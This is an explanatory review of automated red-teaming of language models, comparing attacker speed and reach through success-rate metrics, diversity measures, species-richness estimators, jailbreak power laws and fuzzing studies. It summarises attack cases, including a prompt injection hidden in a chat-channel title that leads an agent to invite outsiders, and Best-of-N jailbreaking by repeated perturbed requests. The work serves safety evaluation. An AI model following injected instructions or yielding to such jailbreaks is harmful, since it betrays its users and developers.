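# Do stronger automated red-teamers find new kinds of failures, or the same ones faster?

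## Automated red-teaming and what counts as a new failure

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In automated red-teaming, a program does the attacking. For AI systems, that program is now usually a language model that writes inputs meant to make another model misbehave. Developers use the results to judge how safe a model is, and often to train the next one. A stronger attacker breaks its target more often and in fewer tries, but a higher success rate does not show whether it also finds kinds of failure that a weaker attacker would never have found.

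An attacker that gets a chatbot to break its rules 1,000 times with the same trick may have found only one flaw, which the developer could repair once. Another that succeeds only ten times, but with ten unrelated tricks, may have found ten flaws. The first attacker still scores a hundred times higher on a simple count of successes, so it helps to distinguish an attacker's *speed* from its *reach*. Speed is how few attempts, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or hours it needs to find a given failure. Reach is the set of different kinds of failure it can find on a realistic budget.

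### One model testing another

US military planners took up red-teaming in the 1960s, using Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Much of the early red-teaming of language models was done by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 manual attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). But manual red-teaming is slow and misses some failures. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within 16 hours, after hostile users got it to post racist and sexual content, and the company admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

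Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wanted fewer such oversights, so they had one language model test another. Their loop has three steps:

1. The *attacker* writes an input.
2. The *target*, meaning the system under test, answers it.
3. The *judge*, which may be a model or a simple rule, decides whether the answer counts as a failure.

Many systems then feed the judge's verdict back to the attacker, which writes more inputs like the ones that worked.

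In the first experiment, the target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The attacker was also Gopher, given a one-line prompt to continue a list of questions to ask someone. The judge was a smaller model that the team had trained to recognise offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward, in this case questions that drew offensive replies. The most successful version got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

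The judge matters as much as the attacker. Perez and colleagues applied a different rule to the replies to the same half a million questions, flagging any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with Gopher's training data. Without changing the attacker, they found 1,709 replies that leaked training text. A judge that detects only insults will never report a leak, however strong the attacker, so when red-teaming misses a kind of failure, the cause may be the judge rather than the attacker.

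Most attacks in this literature are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give the user help they want but its developer's policy forbids. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user places an instruction in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it instead of its user's or developer's instructions. Prompt injections are more dangerous when the model is an AI agent, meaning it can act through tools such as email or a browser. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated attacker to test its Gemini models for this weakness, partly because searching by hand was "slow and inefficient".

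Jailbreaks and injections call for different judges. A general classifier of harmful text can score many jailbreaks. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explained in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that no general judge exists for injections, because the same answer can be right for one user's request and wrong for another's. For example, a link in a reply is fine if the user asked for it, but a failure if the instruction to include it came from a web page. Each injection goal therefore needs its own test.

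### Four senses of "new"

A failure can be new in its *wording*, *technique*, *outcome* or underlying *cause*. Rephrasing an old request changes only the wording. Using role-play instead of a claim of authority to get the target to comply is a new technique. If a chatbot known for insults turns out to leak phone numbers, the outcome is new.

Classifying failures by cause is the most relevant to repair. A *failure class* is a group of failures with the same underlying cause, so that one repair could remove them all. For example, Perez and colleagues' chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, which they traced to the training data, where it occurs 546 times. Many differently worded questions might elicit the joke, but deleting it from the data before training the next model would plausibly prevent all of these failures.

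A failure can be new in one of these senses but not in another. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attacker that looks for prompt injections in agents. In one attack it found, the planted text was in the title of a workplace chat channel with no messages, and the agent went on to invite outsiders into the workspace. Both the hiding place and the outcome would be new to a developer who had worried only about hostile emails. But the attack worked because the model treated text returned by a tool as though its user had written it, a cause as old as prompt injection itself.

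The number of causes depends partly on which repairs are available. If the developer's repair is a filter on message bodies, the channel title needs a second repair and counts as a second failure class. If the repair is a model that reliably ignores instructions in anything a tool returns, both failures belong to one class. Nobody has a settled list of the available repairs for language models.

A finding can be new to the attacker that made it, to the developer, or to everyone. Google keeps a catalogue of attack routes against its Workspace products, which it fills from internal and external programmes, and a finding missing from such a catalogue calls for work even if outsiders have known about it for years. Claims that a finding is new to everyone are much harder to check. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Hu and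 colleagues, 2025) reports 47 vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including 12 "previously undocumented attack patterns". "Undocumented" means that nobody had published them, as far as the team knew, but a simpler attacker might have found the same 12 quickly. The narrowest sense of "new" is the useful one for comparing a weak attacker with a strong one, so a failure class should count as new if the strong attacker finds it and the weak one, given a fair amount of time, does not.

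### Measuring success and speed

The usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR), which commonly means either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test goals that the attacker achieves. A goal is one forbidden request or one unwanted action. *ASR@k* is the share of goals on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. None of these scores measures whether a failure is new in any of the four senses, and the attacker with one trick can score 100% on all of them.

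ASR@k can also rise with no better attack behind it. If a single attempt works with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* independent attempts works with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and a request that gets through once in a hundred tries gets through 98% of the time in 392. The number 392 comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, who took apart a published contest between two jailbreak methods. One had scored 89% and the other 31%. But the winner's figure rested on the best of 392 sampled answers per request and the loser's on a single answer.

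They then tried sending the unaltered request repeatedly. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 repeats at a high randomness setting gave an ASR@50 of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, under a similar though not identical judge. Some of the requests in that test set were barely harmful, which raises every method's score. Even so, a good part of a jailbreak's apparent strength may come from repeated attempts.

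Judges add their own error. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two targets that each have a true failure rate of 50%, and a judge that correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one target and mostly misses on the other, the average ASRs are 60% and 46%. The same problem affects comparisons between two attackers when one tends to elicit odd replies that the judge mislabels.

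*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a variation on ASR that comes a little closer to measuring reach. This metric, "union coverage", is the share of test prompts that at least one variant of an attack breaks. If two variants each break 40% of the prompts, union coverage is 40% when they break the same prompts and 80% when they break entirely different ones. The gap between union coverage and the best single variant's ASR shows whether the variants complement each other, but not whether they exploit different flaws, because different phrasings can exploit the same flaw on different prompts.

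The natural measure of speed is the time or number of attempts to first success. Counting attempts can mislead when attackers need different amounts of computing time per attempt. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared its prompt-injection attacker with three others and found that, with training time spread over the attempts, one attempt took 0.6 seconds of GPU time for its own attacker and between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds for the others. Comparing them only at equal numbers of attempts would have hidden this difference. Speed to first success also doesn't show whether an attacker goes on to find different failures. It may break a target within a minute and then produce only copies of that success for a week.

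### Measuring variety

*Variety* is how much an attacker's attempts or successes differ from one another, and it depends on the measure used. The most common measure uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists by the angle between them. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and values near 0 mean they have little in common. *PLAGUE* (2025), a system for attacks spread over several turns of conversation, uses the standard form, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of successful attacks on one goal.

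Embedding similarity tracks wording and, even more, topic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with one embedding model. Pairs of attacks that shared both goal and technique had an average similarity of 0.72. The average fell to 0.65 when only the technique changed and to 0.35 when only the goal changed, a drop about five times as large. Song and colleagues remove the part of the embedding that encodes the goal before they measure distance. Beutel and colleagues had done much the same two years earlier, after they noticed that their attacker kept asking for satirical opinion columns, each about a different harm.

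Even then, paraphrases can be mistaken for variety. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so they had to penalise length. One rival method they tested scored as fairly varied, but its attacks were "fairly uniform to the human eye".

Whether a variety score covers all attempts or only successful ones also matters. In the jailbreak tests by Beutel and colleagues, a model that simply followed a prompt had the most varied attempts of any method (0.24) but succeeded 1% of the time, while plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time with a variety of 0.02. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports more generally that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that do not work. *JPRO* (2025) combines speed and variety in one measure, the number of attempts an attacker needs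 to find *n* unique attacks on one prompt. It counts attacks as unique if their embedding similarity is below 0.6, so the faults of embeddings also affect this measure.

Counting named strategies comes closer to measuring technique. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to label each attack with its dominant strategy from a list of 35. The researchers then compute the entropy *H* of the labels, which measures how evenly the attacks spread across strategies, and report 2 to the power *H* as an "effective strategy count". Four equally used strategies would give a count of 4. An attacker trained alongside its target scored 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the baseline attacker.

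Such a count is easy to misread because it measures how evenly an attacker uses its strategies, not its reach, meaning how many it can find. An attacker that finds 20 working strategies but uses one of them 95% of the time scores about 1.4, lower than an attacker that divides its efforts evenly between two. A fixed list also has no entry for a strategy nobody has thought of, so the labelling model has to file it under an existing name, and the method is most likely to miss the discoveries that matter most for reach.

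Other researchers draw up a grid of categories and count the cells that contain at least one successful attack. Some search methods, such as MAP-Elites, also use a grid to steer the attacker. He et al. treat each combination of consequence, injection method and hiding place as one "unique vulnerability". ASR and cell count ranked two versions of their attacker in opposite orders. The version that only followed up its initial leads succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and filled 24 cells, while the version that only explored succeeded in 40.0% and filled 81.

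A grid can mix three senses of "new", though, and its cell count multiplies them. One flaw that works through two methods, in four places, for three purposes fills 24 cells. The cell count can also fall while the number of working techniques stays the same. Damianakis and Psounis point out that three defences tested by He and colleagues removed 18.8%, 12.5% and 7.3% of the unique vulnerabilities, which are counted by cell, but none reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

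Damianakis and Psounis use a grid with one dimension, a published classification of injection techniques with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and report the share with at least one success. This avoids the multiplication but is somewhat circular, because their attacker works through the same classification when it writes its attacks. They know this, so they label every attack from its text alone, ignoring the attacker's intended technique, compare attackers at equal numbers of successes, and add an embedding measure that doesn't use the classification. These checks are sensible, but an attacker that works through the classification will still tend to cover it.

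Ideally, researchers would count distinct causes, after removing duplicates. This is the only one of these measures that corresponds to reach as defined above, and it is the hardest to obtain for language models. A programmer can often trace two crashes to the same faulty line of code, but a language model has no such line to find. The system built by He et al. writes a report on each successful attack that names a behavioural cause, such as confusion between a source and an instruction, but naming a cause does not repair it. The direct test is to repair one failure and see which others disappear with it. This is expensive, and retraining changes much else in the model. A crude enough repair also makes all failures appear to share one cause. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request has no jailbreaks left. Where researchers can count causes, they can plot the count against the effort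 spent. The shape of this *discovery curve* changes in different ways when an attacker is faster and when it has longer reach.

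## Theory: why faster search and wider search differ

### One formula and four attackers

A simple model is enough to predict a discovery curve. Suppose that a target has a fixed list of failure classes, and that on every attempt an attacker has a fixed chance *p*<sub>i</sub> of hitting class *i*. If the attempts are independent, the rule for repeated attempts at one request applies to each class, and the average number of classes found in *n* attempts is the sum

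$$E(n)=\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

The formula is older than language models. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on software testing, credits a version of it to Duran and Ntafos, who calculated *p*<sub>i</sub> by multiplying the probability that a random test lands in a given region of the possible inputs by the probability that an input from that region exposes an error. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical account of how AI systems discover things, includes the probability that a verifier accepts a valid find. In red-teaming, then, the attacker has to write the right kind of attack, the target has to fail, and the judge has to detect the failure. If any of these probabilities is zero, *p*<sub>i</sub> is zero, and more attempts will not help.

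The table compares four invented attackers on a target with five failure classes. ASR here means the share of attempts that succeed, and each attempt hits at most one class.

| Attacker | Chance per attempt of hitting classes 1 to 5 | ASR | Classes found in 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 | In 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005, 0.00005, 0 | 5.6% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.99 |
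| Faster | 0.5, 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005, 0 | 56% | 3.39 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Wider | 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005, 0.00005, 0.0005 | 5.6% | 2.83 | 4.38 | 4.99 |
| Narrow | 0.9, 0.00005, 0.000005, 0.0000005, 0 | 90% | 1.05 | 1.45 | 2.44 |

On each attempt, the faster attacker has ten times the baseline's chance of finding any given class. In 1,000 attempts it finds as much as the baseline finds in 10,000, but neither will ever find class five. On a graph with attempts on a logarithmic scale, its discovery curve is the baseline's curve shifted left.

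The wider attacker differs from the baseline only on class five, which it hits about once in 2,000 attempts. This makes little difference early on, but it raises the number of classes the attacker can eventually find from four to five. The wider attacker trails the faster one until about 3,600 attempts and leads after that.

The narrow attacker nearly always succeeds with class one, but is a hundredth as likely as the baseline to succeed with the others. It has the highest ASR of the four and finds the fewest classes. *RedTopic* (2025) found a similar tendency when it compared existing real attack methods: the range of topics in their attacks shrank as ASR rose.

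So ASR ranks the narrow attacker first and cannot distinguish the wider attacker from the baseline. The true rates of those two differ by 0.05 percentage points, and detecting that gap reliably would take well over a million attempts from each. Someone sorting the successful attacks by cause would probably notice class five within a few thousand attempts. ASR@k is no more reliable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two real attacks.

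### How a finite budget blurs the difference

Class four shows why "faster" and "new" are hard to separate in practice. In a test of 1,000 attempts, the faster attacker has a 39% chance of finding this class and the baseline has a 5% chance. If each attacker runs one such test and only the faster one finds class four, the developer may conclude that it found a new kind of failure. The baseline would have found it too, after 20,000 attempts on average.

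Whether that counts as new depends on how long an attempt takes. At one minute each, 20,000 attempts take two weeks, which a developer could reasonably be expected to spend. If the baseline's chance were one in a billion, the average wait would be about 1,900 years, and the difference between that chance and zero would not matter in practice. Because the failures a red-teamer can reach depend on the time available, a large enough gain in speed lets it reach more of them.

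Some attackers have no chance of finding certain failures. An attacker that writes only text cannot find a weakness in how the target reads images, and one that sends single messages cannot find a failure that takes five turns of conversation. But a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so for most failures, attackers differ only in how likely they are to find them. In practice, a tester can compare two attackers by giving the weaker one more attempts. If ten times as many attempts close the gap, the stronger attacker was about ten times faster. If the gap remains after as many attempts as the tester can run, the tester can treat it as a difference in reach, though the weaker attacker might still close it with far more attempts.

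### Estimating what an attacker has yet to find

Someone testing a real system doesn't know the chances in the table and has only a log of attempts, with the successful ones sorted into classes. Ecologists face the same problem when they trap insects in a rain forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme applied their statistical methods to *fuzzers*, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. In his framework, STADS (software testing and analysis as discovery of species), each input corresponds to an individual animal and each kind of program behaviour to a species. For a red-teamer, the species are failure classes.

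Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample hold almost all the information about the species still missing from it. Several failure classes that have each turned up once suggest that more rare classes remain to be found, while a class that has turned up 500 times gives little information about what is left.

The first estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and Turing's part in it goes back to his wartime work on the Enigma codes. Let *f*₁ be the number of classes that have occurred exactly once in *n* attempts. The chance that the next attempt shows a new class is then about

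$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is because any one of the *n* attempts, if it had come last, would have shown something new only if no other attempt had hit the same class. Exactly *f*₁ of the attempts meet this condition.

The second estimate, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, concerns the total number of classes. If *S* is the number found so far and *f*₂ the number that have occurred exactly twice, the estimated total is

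$$S+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose 1,000 attempts have turned up 12 failure classes, of which three occurred once and one occurred twice. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new class is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so finding one should take about 330 more attempts on average. The estimated total is 12 + 9/2 = 16.5 classes, so four or five are probably still missing.

With counts this small, the total is very rough. If two classes had occurred twice instead of one, it would have been 14.25. Chao1 is also designed as a lower bound. For rare classes, the expected numbers seen zero times, once and twice are close to

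$$\sum_i e^{-np_i},\qquad \sum_i np_i\,e^{-np_i},\qquad \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(np_i)^2e^{-np_i}$$

Suppose an attacker has hit *f*₁ classes of failure exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, and has missed *f*₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that *f*₁² is at most about 2*f*₀*f*₂, so the number of unseen classes, *f*₀, is at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). This bound is close to the true number if the missed classes are about as hard to hit as those hit once. If some are far harder, the log contains no trace of them, and the real total may be much larger.

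Böhme tried both estimates with AFL, a widely used fuzzer, counting distinct paths through a program because crashes were too rare to count. After 24 hours and 125 million inputs to an image library, 95 paths had occurred once and 42 twice. From these counts, the estimated chance of finding a new path was below one in a million per input, and the estimated share of paths already found was about 98%. For an XML parser, the estimate after 48 hours gave a lower bound of roughly 9,900 total paths. The fuzzer had found about 10,800 after 800 hours, so a tester who took the lower bound as the total would have been wrong.

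### When the estimates hold

The estimates depend on someone having sorted the log into the correct classes. Böhme notes that even taxonomic experts were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee, and there is less agreement on the boundaries between failure classes in language models than between bumblebee species. Splitting classes too finely creates more classes that appear only once, which raises both estimates. In the extreme case, where the tester counts every success as its own class, *f*₁/*n* equals the ASR.

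They also assume that the attacker's chances stay roughly constant. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps the inputs that reached something new and builds later inputs from them. In one run, the number of paths it had found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, then rose sharply. The estimates made before the rise were badly wrong. Böhme found that the problem fades in long runs, since a fuzzer that makes fewer discoveries has fewer new inputs to build on.

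A red-teamer that trains on its own successes may have a worse problem, because training can narrow its search. Avestimehr and colleagues model a loop that generates candidates, checks them and retrains on the accepted ones. In the simplest version, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of an already accepted find, relative to one not yet made, by a constant factor. If that factor is 2, 20 rounds multiply the odds by about a million. The generator can end up repeating its early successes and, with some probability, never reach others that it could have reached at the start. A baseline attacker could turn into the narrow one in the table in this way.

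The remedy they analyse is a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting distribution. It limits how far the probability of the neglected finds can fall, but it cannot raise a probability that started at zero. They say the loop needs a separate mechanism for that, such as mutation, broader exploration or human guidance. They also warn that the Good–Turing estimate describes only the current batch from the current generator. For example, a generator that has collapsed onto one trick produces almost no one-off results, so the estimate suggests that little is left to find, even though the results are repetitive only because the generator no longer produces other kinds of attack.

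Even if all the assumptions hold, both estimates apply only to the attacker that produced the log. Böhme states this limit explicitly, comparing a fuzzer to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. If the baseline attacker in the table ran for a very long time, its estimated total would settle at four classes, with almost no chance of a new one. That would be correct for the baseline, but it would not show that class five exists. Böhme calls the number of species within a fuzzer's search space its *effectiveness* and the number it discovers per input its *efficiency*, which are close to reach and speed.

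*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. One of its definitions of an unseen failure is a failure that the developer's existing fixes would not have dealt with, which is close to the definition of a failure class by repair. The paper's main addition is an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure that stays valid whenever the tester stops. The usual error bounds for Good–Turing hold at a sample size chosen in advance, but testers tend to look at the results as they come in and stop when the numbers look good.

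One test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, with a language model and a clustering step sorting the failures into 538 classes. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing an unseen failure. That is a lot of testing for a fairly weak assurance, and the bound gives trivial and catastrophic failures equal weight.

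The sessions came from ordinary use, so the result is weak evidence about what a hostile user would find. Li and colleagues can correct for a test that samples tasks in different proportions from deployment, but only if the tester knows the ratio of each task's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the test, and that ratio has an upper limit. Nobody knows this ratio for a stronger attacker that has yet to appear, and it has no upper limit for a kind of attack that the tester never tries.

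### How quickly the next find gets harder

The table treats speed and reach as separate switches. A model by Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describes them with two continuous parameters instead. Lohn and Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted to know how AI might change the search for software vulnerabilities. They assume that the number of new vulnerabilities found per week falls as a power of the time *t* spent searching:

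$$R(t)=C\,t^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is the initial rate, and *α* measures how much harder each find is than the last. With *α* = 0.4, a searcher in its hundredth week still finds 16% as many new vulnerabilities as in its first, but with *α* = 2 it finds only 0.01% as many. The total found over time levels off if *α* is above 1, as though the searcher had run out of things it could find, and keeps growing for as long as the search continues if *α* is below 1. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that no real program has infinitely many flaws, so an *α* below 1 can describe only the years before the supply runs low.

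They took *α* from earlier studies, which put it between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and at about 0.4 for the crowd of outsiders paid to report flaws through a bug bounty programme. They interpreted a small *α* as a sign of creativity, because it means a searcher keeps finding unfamiliar flaws after the easy ones are gone.

*α* depends on the target as well as the searcher. Avestimehr and colleagues show that if the chances of the different finds follow a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most likely has a chance proportional to 1/*i*<sup>z</sup> with *z* above 1, then the number of attempts needed to make *D* distinct finds grows as *D*<sup>z</sup>. This means the rate of new finds falls as a power of the number of attempts, with exponent 1 − 1/*z*. A *z* of about 1.67 gives the bounty crowd's 0.4, and doubling the finds then takes about 3.2 times as many attempts. An unimaginative searcher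 with fixed chances would produce the same curve if the software contained enough rare flaws. Two values of *α* can therefore be used to compare searchers only if both searchers worked on the same target.

Lohn and Jackson then imagine two AI systems that improve on the human crowd, whose initial rate they put at about six vulnerabilities a week. One keeps the crowd's *α* of 0.4 but works ten times faster. The other, more creative system keeps the crowd's initial rate but has an *α* of 0.04, a tenth of the crowd's. The faster system finds more at first, but the more creative one eventually finds more per week and, if both run long enough, more in total.

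How long the creative system takes to catch up depends on what "ten times faster" means, which Lohn and Jackson leave open. If it means ten times the initial rate, the creative system matches the faster system's weekly rate after about 11 and a half years and its total after roughly four decades. If it means doing ten weeks' work in one, the faster system's weekly rate is only about four times the crowd's, because it also reaches the harder finds ten times sooner. The creative system then matches its weekly rate after about 46 weeks and its total after about three years. The second meaning corresponds to the faster attacker in the table.

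On either meaning, a short test favours the faster system. Lohn and Jackson prefer speed for a developer who wants to clear out flaws before release, because a creative searcher would keep finding new ones for years afterwards, for attackers as well as defenders. But their model assumes that any flaw one searcher can find, another would eventually find too, so it can show a creative searcher pulling ahead but not which flaws only that searcher would find.

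### Repeated attempts and the rarest failures

Jailbreak researchers have measured a closely related curve, with test goals in place of failure classes. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took 159 harmful requests and sent each to a model up to 10,000 times with random superficial changes, until one version worked. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of requests that had got through at least once was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Across many models, the results came close to a power law in the number of attempts *N*:

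$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)=a\,N^{-b}$$

When ASR@N is high, the left-hand side is roughly the share of requests that have never got through. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that *b* is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts only about halve the left-hand side. The pattern was regular enough that Hughes and colleagues could use the first 1,000 text attempts to predict the ASR after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

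If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a single request never gets through in *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data and found that individual requests do behave this way. The power law appears only in the average over requests, because some are far harder than others.

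A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is a power law, although every term in the average falls exponentially. The easy requests drop out almost at once, and from then on the average depends on the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version in both directions, under mild conditions. The average follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*<sup>b−1</sup>.

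One model, Llama 3 8B, had seemed to be an exception because its ASR rose faster than any power law. The theorem explains this too, because every request succeeded within the budget, leaving no long tail of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

An exponent well below 1 implies that a great many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one attempt. With *b* = 0.28, the share of requests whose chance is below some small value *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>0.28</sup>. If 100 requests have a chance below one in 1,000, about 52 of them have a chance below one in 10,000, and 28 below one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore breaks about half of the remaining requests.

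The discovery formula has the same structure, except that it sums over failure classes instead of averaging over requests. If the chances of hitting different classes have a similar tail, an attacker will keep finding new classes for a very long time, at an ever slower pace, even if it learns nothing. A late discovery is then weak evidence that an attacker has become more inventive. The ASR@N curve does not show whether a request has a tiny chance of success or none. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their method may eventually break any request, but this would be false if even a few requests had *p* = 0. The curve would then level off below 100%, but perhaps only after far more than 10,000 attempts.

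The exact law is still in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate because the difficulty of requests is closer to log-normally distributed, with fewer extremely hard cases than a power law would need. If so, extrapolating far with a fixed exponent would understate the attacker's eventual success. Any such curve also depends on the attempts differing from one another, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out. If a target always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating that input doesn't help the attacker.

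*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the tail to predict failures too rare to turn up in testing. The researchers estimate the chance that each query in an evaluation set triggers the unwanted behaviour. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, on a scale where theory predicts the extreme tail should be straight, and extend it to the worst query in, say, a million. Ten points are few, and the researchers warn that the forecast is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the set. The forecast covers a million more queries of the same sort, so it doesn't account for failures that only a different sort of query would trigger.

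## Software fuzzing: what more computing power finds

Software engineers were studying fuzzers, a type of automated attacker, decades before anyone red-teamed a language model. An engineer can run the same fuzzer on 100 times as many computers, so fuzzing shows what speed alone achieves. Engineers can also trace most crashes to a mistake in the code, which lets them count the kinds of failures directly.

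### How a fuzzer works

Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the loop that most popular fuzzers follow:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from a pool. The pool starts with a few examples called *seeds*, such as ordinary pictures if the software reads images.
2. It changes the input at random, for example by flipping a bit.
3. It runs the software on the changed input and records any error, along with which parts of the code ran.
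4. If there was an error, it reports the input. If there was none but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, it adds the input to the pool.

The last step is called *coverage guidance*. Suppose a bug lies behind three checks in a row, and a random change has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past each. A fuzzer that started afresh every time would need about a billion attempts to reach the bug, while one that built on each success would need about 3,000.

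A fuzzer usually detects a bug by the crash it causes. Some memory errors don't cause a crash, so testers add *sanitizers*, which *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury, 2020) describes as extra assertions inserted into the program. The fuzzer also needs a *fuzz target*, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to some part of the software. It can only find bugs in code that the fuzz target leads to.

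### More machines, same method

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, asked how many more bugs a tester finds by adding machines. They ran two widely used fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. LibFuzzer ran for six hours at a time, four times on each of 263 programs and 20 times on each of another 25 with known vulnerabilities. AFL ran ten times on each of six programs, for several days on five of them and for 90 days on the sixth, the XML library libxml2.

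Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the time stamps in each run's record by the number of machines, so a minute on 256 machines represents a little over four hours on one. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and lose no time coordinating, so real clusters would do worse.

Böhme and Falk found that more machines find the same bugs proportionally faster. One machine needs about six hours to find what 512 machines find in less than a minute. But finding new bugs at a steady rate requires exponentially more machines, because each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities. When they plotted the extra vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines, a straight line explained at least 97% of the variation. New code was just as hard to reach, and sometimes harder. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64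 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

Dividing every time stamp by 512 makes every find 512 times faster, so the finding about the same bugs is true by construction. The finding about new bugs is an empirical result because it depends on when bugs were discovered in the original runs.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs the same fuzzers on 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical bugs, which it fixes. An attacker with the same fuzzers would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month, and might find fewer even then. This favors defenders, as long as the attacker has no better method.

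### Why each new bug costs more

Their explanation uses the discovery formula from STADS, in which each bug has a fixed chance *p* of being found on each attempt. On a logarithmic scale of attempts, the chance of having found a given bug stays near zero for a long time, rises steeply over a fairly short stretch, then stays near one. The rise comes later for harder bugs. If the rises are evenly spaced, the expected number of bugs found follows a straight line on this scale.

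A simple case shows where the doubling comes from. Suppose the easiest bug has a chance of 1/2 per attempt, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. For a small *p*,

$$\left(1-\tfrac{p}{2}\right)^{2n}\approx(1-p)^n$$

so after twice as many attempts, each bug is about as likely to remain hidden as the next-easier bug was before. The whole pattern moves along by one place, and the fuzzer finds one more bug on average. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs with chances spread in a similar way and got nearly the same straight line as in their data. They present the simulation as an explanation and say it proves nothing.

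When the number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of time, the discovery rate falls as 1/*t*. In Lohn and Jackson's formula, this means *α* = 1, which lies between their figures for simple fuzzers (2 to 4) and for the bug bounty crowd (0.4). The fuzzer keeps finding bugs, but the wait for each new one is a multiple of the wait for the one before.

Böhme and Falk point out exceptions to this rule. If only one bug is left, or all the remaining bugs are equally hard to find, doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of finding a given bug, until that chance nears 63%. The pattern can also shift during a run. In the 90-day runs on libxml2, coverage followed one straight line, increased suddenly, and then followed another.

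The evidence on vulnerabilities is narrower than the main result. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, and Böhme and Falk counted one known vulnerability for each of the 25 programs, so each "new" vulnerability is the first crash in another program. They did not measure how long a fuzzer takes to find more bugs in the same program, though their coverage results are for single programs and show a similar pattern.

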